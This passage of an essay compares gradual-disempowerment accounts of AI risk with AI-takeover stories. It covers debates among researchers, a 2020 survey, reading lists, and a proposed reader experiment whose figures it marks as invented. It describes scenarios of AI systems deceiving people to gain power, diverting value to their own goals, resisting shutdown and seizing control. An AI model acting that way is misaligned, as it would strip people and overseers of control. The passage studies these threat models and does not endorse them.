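An early commenter on the paper thought it more likely that power would end up with a small group of people, or with plainly misaligned AI, than that everyone would gradually lose it. The commenter assumed that AI systems wouldn't lie egregiously, that they wouldn't get strong property rights before people had good reason to trust them, and that there would be no world war. Under those assumptions, shareholders would still receive the profits of AI-run companies, and the commenter couldn't see how they would lose their purchasing power. The commenter also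 argued that if people were starving while the state built gold statues for AI gods, a politician could win an election by promising to stop.

A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these assumptions failing completely, though the one about AI rights would probably fail first. Much of the harm that businesses do comes from ruthless competition and doesn't require lying. A chief executive who notices such harm can stop their own company from causing it, but can't stop its rivals.

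Tom Davidson, who had also worked on the 2020 review of principal-agent research, developed the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepted that citizens might lose their influence once governments no longer needed them. But he argued that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If the systems earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax anything above that.

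Davidson also couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, they would have truthful AI advisers, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He added that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond.

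Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect customs in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say over the rates or the money. Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way more peacefully after seeing what happened to Louis XVI of France. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. The kings' power also passed to other people, so the example fits Davidson's expectation at least as well as Kulveit's.

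Another co-author suggested a more direct route. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power on the condition that an AI takes over afterwards. Rulers who refused such deals would fall behind, so even far-sighted ones would feel pressure to accept. Davidson asked why the ruler wouldn't hand over to an AI that represented the ruler's interests. The co-author thought that safe systems might perform so much worse that competition would keep people from using them. Davidson would count that as a misalignment problem, so they disagree partly about what "solving alignment" means.

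### Can institutions repair one another?

Kulveit complained in the "shell games" post that critics keep shifting the job of protecting people between institutions. If he says that workers will lose their income, they say the state will redistribute wealth. If he says the state will stop looking after people, they point to democratic culture, and if he says culture may drift, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they assume that some healthy institution will always be left to help.

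Davidson asked, conversely, why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in good condition if they influence one another and are in fairly good condition now.

Either could happen, as a small invented model shows. Suppose people's influence over the economy and over the state both start at 100, and AI takes away two points a year from each. Each institution at full strength also repairs 10% of the damage to the other every year, and proportionally less as it weakens. People's influence then settles at about 72. If AI takes away three points a year, their influence falls to zero, because the repairs never exceed 2.5 points a year. Even in the slower case, a shock that pushed both kinds of influence below about 28 would be permanent. Kulveit's argument therefore depends on how quickly AI weakens institutions compared with how quickly they can repair one another, and nobody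 has measured either.

Davidson was sceptical, but he wrote a more detailed scenario than the paper does. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that give their owners a little of the value they create and divert more than 99% of it to worthless goals of their own. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that making paperclips might be a perfectly good use of resources if an AI wants to, and they avoid products that warn them about the future. Countries can't agree to stop, because none will let a foreign AI inspect its training data. People survive, but nearly all the universe's resources are wasted.

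Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, partly because culture often changes when older generations die, and in his scenario they might live on. The AI systems in the scenario are also misaligned, though they don't seek power. He then tried a version in which alignment is solved and companies sell flattering AI because truthful AI makes them look bad. He found it more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that the market would suppress every warning.

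### Models and measures from 2026

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a timescale. It argues that governments spend their money on visible crises, so the experts who might foresee slower ones leave. Eventually too few people are able to challenge AI decisions, and the systems go on applying values that people no longer hold. In Sahoo's simulations, this loss of expertise becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard protections, such as ways for people to contest a decision. These forecasts are useful only if real governments lose expertise at the simulated speed. Sahoo expects attempts to rebuild the expertise to fail because they would compete for money with the latest crisis, but a government could choose to fund them after a sufficiently frightening failure.

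Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out such decisions. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, although English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. Kulveit and colleagues would add that automated police could make a revolt hopeless. But people could revolt before those police exist, so the order of events matters a great deal, and their paper doesn't specify it.

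Other work tries to measure disempowerment. The 2025 paper suggested tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such measures can't distinguish helpful uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may just be getting more done. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of control to distinguish steering outcomes from being lucky. Someone who receives a generous income whatever they do is lucky but isn't steering anything, which could be true of every citizen in the tax example after redistribution.

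Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises the findings as patterns that undermine users' autonomy and signs that the potential for this is growing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI alone does. If people in those teams let AI replace their own judgement, important work could stop reflecting human values even though humans still officially do it. This adds an early stage to the story, but chatbot conversations can't show whether an institution such as a parliament has lost control.

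Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) suggests a useful test for gradual disempowerment, though it doesn't model the process. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others turn against you. American companies saved money by moving factories abroad, and now even military supply chains depend on China. Trade figures recorded the savings but not the lost autonomy. By this test, the citizens in the tax example lose their autonomy when the state can cut off their income without hurting itself, even if it never does.

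### A mechanism without a plot

A plot doesn't necessarily make an argument more concrete. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual disempowerment summary* opens in 2040, in a world of abundant money and charming AI companions where the reader has no job and no power to change anything, but the scene doesn't explain how the world got that way. The tax example explains why a government might stop paying for schools, even though it has no date or setting.

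Kulveit and colleagues answer some of the six questions better than others. They name kinds of institution and give each a motive, but they don't describe any particular AI system. They explain clearly how an ordinary taxpayer would lose influence, but only sketch how a head of government would. The endings they consider possible range from prosperity without influence to extinction. They give no dates, although Mowshowitz thought people might pass the point of no return in less than five to ten years, perhaps long before anyone died.

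*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues account for both the loss and its permanence by arguing that people whom no institution needs have little to bargain with. This explains irreversibility better than most of the obstacles Clarke listed in 2020, which mainly cause delay. But the argument requires AI to replace soldiers and police as well as office workers, and to do so before people react.

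The paper doesn't specify which indicator values would count against its argument, but its tax mechanism is easier to check than most of the April 2021 story. Researchers could examine whether public services and voters' influence declined in countries whose governments came to rely less on taxing workers, compared with similar countries. If they usually didn't decline, the argument would be much weaker. There is no historical record that could similarly test the part of the April 2021 story in which machines seize the cameras.

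The 2025 argument is more concrete than Christiano's April 2021 story about how ordinary citizens lose their influence. It describes the mechanism, though it doesn't name particular actors as responsible. It is less concrete about how everyone else loses influence. In Christiano's story, machines seize the data centres and stop anyone who interferes, but Kulveit and colleagues describe no comparable step that removes the last people in charge.

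## How gradual stories fared against takeover stories

If readers turn away from stories with missing steps, gradual failure stories should have done worse than takeover stories. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that discussion of existential risk often neglects gradual catastrophes, which it calls "accumulative". In these, smaller disruptions wear down economic and political structures until society passes a critical threshold. The paper contrasts them with "decisive" catastrophes, such as an overt takeover by a superintelligence.

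Among AI safety researchers, though, Christiano's abstract 2019 post did very well. Takeover stories have had more visible success with the wider public, but they also had advantages there that were unrelated to their level of detail.

### What researchers thought likely

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They published the main results in June 2021 in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

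Earlier surveys had asked experts how likely a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the newer survey by Carlier and colleagues, describes one such survey, of 550 people in 2012–2014. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at around 20%, and people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Carlier and colleagues instead asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways.

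The "Superintelligence" scenario was a quick takeover by a single hostile AI, as in Bostrom's book. Two more scenarios, Part I and Part II, came from Christiano's post. The survey described Part I as people losing "some influence over the future", and Part II as people going extinct or being left without any influence. The remaining two were a war that AI makes worse and the deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

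The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The average for Part I was 18%, compared with 16% each for Part II and the Superintelligence scenario. This two-point difference means little because the 75 respondents disagreed so much. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die).

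Part I still did well to match the takeover stories. The Superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any of the others, while Part I was half of a short post. Respondents also judged it before Clarke published his attempt to fill its gaps and eight months before the April 2021 story. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. These researchers were clearly willing to take seriously stories that nobody had yet told in detail, although any catch-all option collects probability from many small possibilities.

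Vague wording could have raised Part I's score. People need to lose only "some" influence for it to come true, and a less specific description fits more futures. A respondent who expected something bad to happen but was unsure what might have counted it under Part I.

The survey's wording also worked against Part I, because Carlier and colleagues told respondents to exclude any case in which Part II or the Superintelligence scenario also occurs. Suppose two people both expect ten years of failing proxies, after which many AI systems seize power. One might count this as Part I because people had lost their influence before the seizure, and the other as Part II because of how it ended. Christiano had agreed in 2019 that a takeover would follow Part I within about a year, so the question divided what he saw as continuous. The researchers acknowledged problems with how they had separated the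 scenarios and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario, which had the most written about it, and moved towards a group of scenarios that included several with very little written about them. In this respect the answers favoured the newer stories. That doesn't necessarily mean respondents found the Superintelligence scenario less believable, because they may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

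### What happened when researchers sorted the stories

In September 2021, researchers who compared seven published scenarios counted Part I, a gradual failure story, as an AI takeover. They did so because they defined takeover broadly, as any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, even if no one seizes power.

The comparison did make the gradual stories easier to tell apart. It treated a training target as a set of camera feeds that an AI tries to make look good. In Part I, the feeds are so rich that AI systems could hardly wipe people out without the feeds showing it, so there is perhaps an even chance that they leave some humans alone. The feeds in the April 2021 story are easier to fool, which makes survival much less likely. The companies in Critch's Production Web try to maximise output whether or not people approve, so extinction is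 the only likely ending.

If the machines pursue a cruder target, the point of no return also comes earlier, because they don't first have to become clever enough to make things look fine. But a cruder target should also cause more visible accidents, so the story has to assume fiercer competition to explain why nobody stops. Even after this sorting, Part I still had no identifiable moment when the loss becomes irreversible.

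A follow-up analysis that month compared what each story has to assume. A fast takeover story needs an AI that can defeat everyone from a weak starting position. Part I doesn't, because people hand over power themselves, but it needs a reason for companies and governments to keep deploying dangerous systems for years. The historical evidence is mixed. Countries that had nuclear weapons didn't use them in every war where they might have helped, but climate change, which was also Clarke's precedent, suggests that people can take a long time to respond to a danger. AI would be more like fossil fuels if its profits came early and its damage came late and fell mostly on people other than its owners.

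The analysis also found that the danger is greatest when short-term repairs work moderately well. If developers can't stop even the first ten frauds by the investment adviser in the April story, clients will abandon AI advisers while they can still manage without them. If developers can stop every fraud, there is no disaster. The worst case is that they stop the first ten, everyone moves their pension to an AI adviser, and the eleventh fraud is too sophisticated for them to stop.

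This suggests why readers complained so much about missing steps in gradual stories. A writer can explain a fast takeover mostly by the machine's abilities, but has to explain a gradual failure through years of decisions by voters, executives and generals, any of whom might have behaved differently. A gradual story will therefore leave more steps unexplained than a takeover story of the same length.

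Members of DeepMind's safety team sorted the literature again in November 2022, this time by technical cause and path to catastrophe. The technical cause could be bad feedback during training, or a goal that goes wrong in new situations, as in the maze with red doors. The path could be a misaligned system that seeks power, or complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Five of the accounts they reviewed, including Part II, combined both technical causes and led to a power-seeking system, as did the team's own consensus account. They hadn't analysed the path through interacting systems much, although a story like the Production Web fits most naturally there.

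One reader was surprised that the team considered deliberate deception by a power-seeking AI the most probable failure. The reader argued that training on human approval already rewards actions that fool people, so the story in Part I needs fewer assumptions and should get more probability. One of the researchers answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is that doom happens, which is no use. The researcher said a good added detail should keep most of the probability and give researchers something to work on. Deliberate deception does this, because if an AI knows it is doing something its designers don't want, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. The researcher also thought deliberate deception was much more likely, guessing odds of about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception.

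Another commenter asked the reader why deception alone would lead to catastrophe. A chatbot that deceived everyone it talked to would harm some people, but the harm might stop there. The reader replied that companies would put AI in charge of much of the economy because it was profitable, and that systems which deceived people in ways that gained power would tend to make more money and so spread. On this account, the market selects for systems that acquire power, whether or not they seek it. Christiano had likewise come to think that misaligned power-seeking was the main thing that would make the loss permanent. Attempts to fill in the missing steps in Part I tend to make it more like a takeover story.

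### Votes, links and reading lists

Rohin Shah nominated Christiano's *What failure looks like* for the *2019 Review*, in which 88 LessWrong users evaluated 116 posts. They voted a few months before Christiano published his more detailed story. The 61 voters with the highest standing on the site ranked *What failure looks like* first and the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* second, even though Christiano's post was more abstract and the introduction had more exact definitions.

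More than 200 posts and comments on LessWrong and related forums linked to *What failure looks like* between 2019 and April 2026, though many are cross-posts, so the total counts some pieces twice. They include literature reviews, a large funder's list of research it wanted to support, and an adaptation of the idea to the future of animals. Some are critical, such as a 2024 post whose title says that Christiano's scenario "is not an existential risk".

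Takeover stories have also attracted many links. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranks LessWrong posts published in 2022 by the votes received by the pieces that link to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster came first, with 158 links, and Ajeya Cotra's account of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover came fifth, with 83. Christiano's post has clearly drawn attention too, with over 200 links in seven years, but its total isn't directly comparable with theirs because it has had longer to collect links.

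Links are a poor measure of whether people find a story convincing, however. Christiano's post may have been easier to cite because it was abstract. A writer who wants to mention in passing that AI might go wrong without a dramatic takeover can link to a short, general post. If the post had specified drones, auditors and a three-year takeoff, the same writer might have hesitated, because the link would seem to endorse all of those details.

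Teachers also used Christiano's post. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) links to it and describes an introductory course, with a week on threat models, for people who may know little about machine learning. Another syllabus made the post required reading in its week on threat models and listed Clarke's clarification of Part I as optional. One exercise was to compare influence-seeking systems with profit-seeking companies and work out what keeps the companies in check. A later syllabus set aside fifteen minutes for reading the April 2021 story and fifteen for discussing it.

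Christiano's 2019 post is optional in the 2024 *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, written for a programme that trains AI safety researchers, while part of a chapter from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a core reading. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* recommends the post alongside *AI 2027*, a long takeover scenario published in April 2025. It allows three hours for *AI 2027*, with advice to skim, and fifteen minutes each for Christiano's post and the April 2021 story.

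Courses have added the more detailed of Christiano's two stories without dropping the abstract one. This is about the fairest comparison available, because the same person wrote both for the same audience. It is some evidence against the idea that readers had been waiting for detail. However, the abstract story, published in 2019, had a two-year head start, and course organisers often keep a reading that already works.

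A student course at MIT also teaches gradual disempowerment. In *Week 4*, on threat models, it lists "gradual human disempowerment" with bioterrorism and cyberwarfare among its "concrete catastrophic risk scenarios". The organisers evidently thought the risk was concrete enough to teach without a plot, but they ended the week with a narrative scenario that ties these risks together and shows how they might develop over the next few years.

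### Outside the field

Takeover stories have had the most visible successes with the general public. *AI 2027* follows a race between the United States and China almost month by month. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

These successes don't establish that the public prefers abrupt stories. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, governments let AI run more and more of the economy for a few years before it kills nearly everyone, a gradual stretch followed by a violent end, as in the April 2021 story. *AI 2027* also has dates, charts and a named author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI. The book had a commercial publisher and a title that reveals the ending. Judging what the takeover contributed would require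 a gradual story of similar length with similar promotion.

Journalists don't always choose the more dramatic version. Vox's 2019 article on Christiano's post made Part II sound gentler than he had intended.

In January 2025, a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared the first International AI Safety Report for governments. The report distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them effectively, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. This distinction is close to the one between gradual failure and takeover, although an active loss of control could also take years.

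Takeover stories are easier for an official to act on than gradual ones. Before a model is released, a government laboratory can test whether it deceives evaluators or resists being switched off. But no test of the model alone would show that a ministry has begun to approve whatever it recommends. Someone would have to study the ministry for years, and the results might still be unclear. If officials rejected 30% of the AI's recommendations in the first year and 2% in the fifth, they might have stopped thinking for themselves, or the AI might have become much better at the job.

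### Other reasons to prefer a takeover story

Researchers might also pay attention to takeover stories partly because they are easier to test. A doctoral student can spend a year looking for deception in a model and publish the result, but would find it hard to run an experiment on competition between states, however precisely somebody described it. This was partly why the DeepMind researcher had valued deliberate deception as a detail.

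A takeover story also has a culprit and an event. A film can show a machine seizing a data centre, and the audience knows whom to blame. Part I describes millions of systems, none of which does anything decisive. More detail wouldn't necessarily supply a culprit. Critch gave his fastest version a day-by-day timetable, but his point was that no particular machine is responsible.

Part I sounds familiar to many people, who already believe that companies capture regulators and that police departments manipulate their figures. A reader could agree with every example in the post and still conclude that the remedy is better campaign finance law. Extra detail might make that conclusion more likely, because a full account of a company misleading its regulator looks more like an ordinary scandal than a sentence about humanity losing control of its future does.

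Finally, readers disagree about whether gradually losing power to AI would be bad. When Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be a good thing. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, but they didn't necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. AI systems might also have interests that deserve consideration, and humans could live off legally protected property, as retired people do.

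Another commenter asked why a superintelligent AI would obey such laws, when chimpanzees and dolphins could never have used a legal system to keep people out of their habitats. If AI systems also earned better returns on their investments, they could end up owning nearly everything. These are strong replies, but people would hardly have this argument about a story in which machines kill everybody. The author of a gradual story has to persuade readers both that the outcome could happen and that it would be a catastrophe.

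All of these explanations fit the record about as well as vagueness does, and several could be true at once. Vagueness fits the public's response better than the researchers', because experts could fill in missing steps themselves or ask Christiano in the comments, while newspaper readers had only the story. But even for the public, the evidence consists of a few prominent successes that differ from gradual stories in many ways besides detail, so the claim that vagueness held gradual stories back is unproven.

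### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could test the claim by giving different versions of a story to randomly chosen readers. Suppose 2,000 people each read one of four accounts of the same length. Two describe a gradual failure and two a takeover. One account of each kind explains how every stage leads to the next, while the other uses the space for scenery, such as what people eat and how their houses look. Afterwards, everyone says whether governments should spend more on preventing such an outcome. The percentages who say yes, which are invented, might look like this:

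| Story | Scenery | Steps explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual failure | 30% | 42% |
| Takeover | 50% | 62% |

The gap between the vague gradual story and the well-explained takeover story was 32 percentage points, with 12 points due to the missing steps and 20 to the kind of story. Someone who compared only those two stories might attribute the whole gap to vagueness. With 500 readers in each group, a 12-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the steps made no difference to the gradual story, its defenders would do better to look for a culprit or a publisher than to add more mechanism.

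The experimenters should also ask readers how probable they think the story is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could only happen if the first group's did. Readers might make the same mistake with a gradual story and find it more convincing when it has more detail, even though each added detail could turn out to be false.
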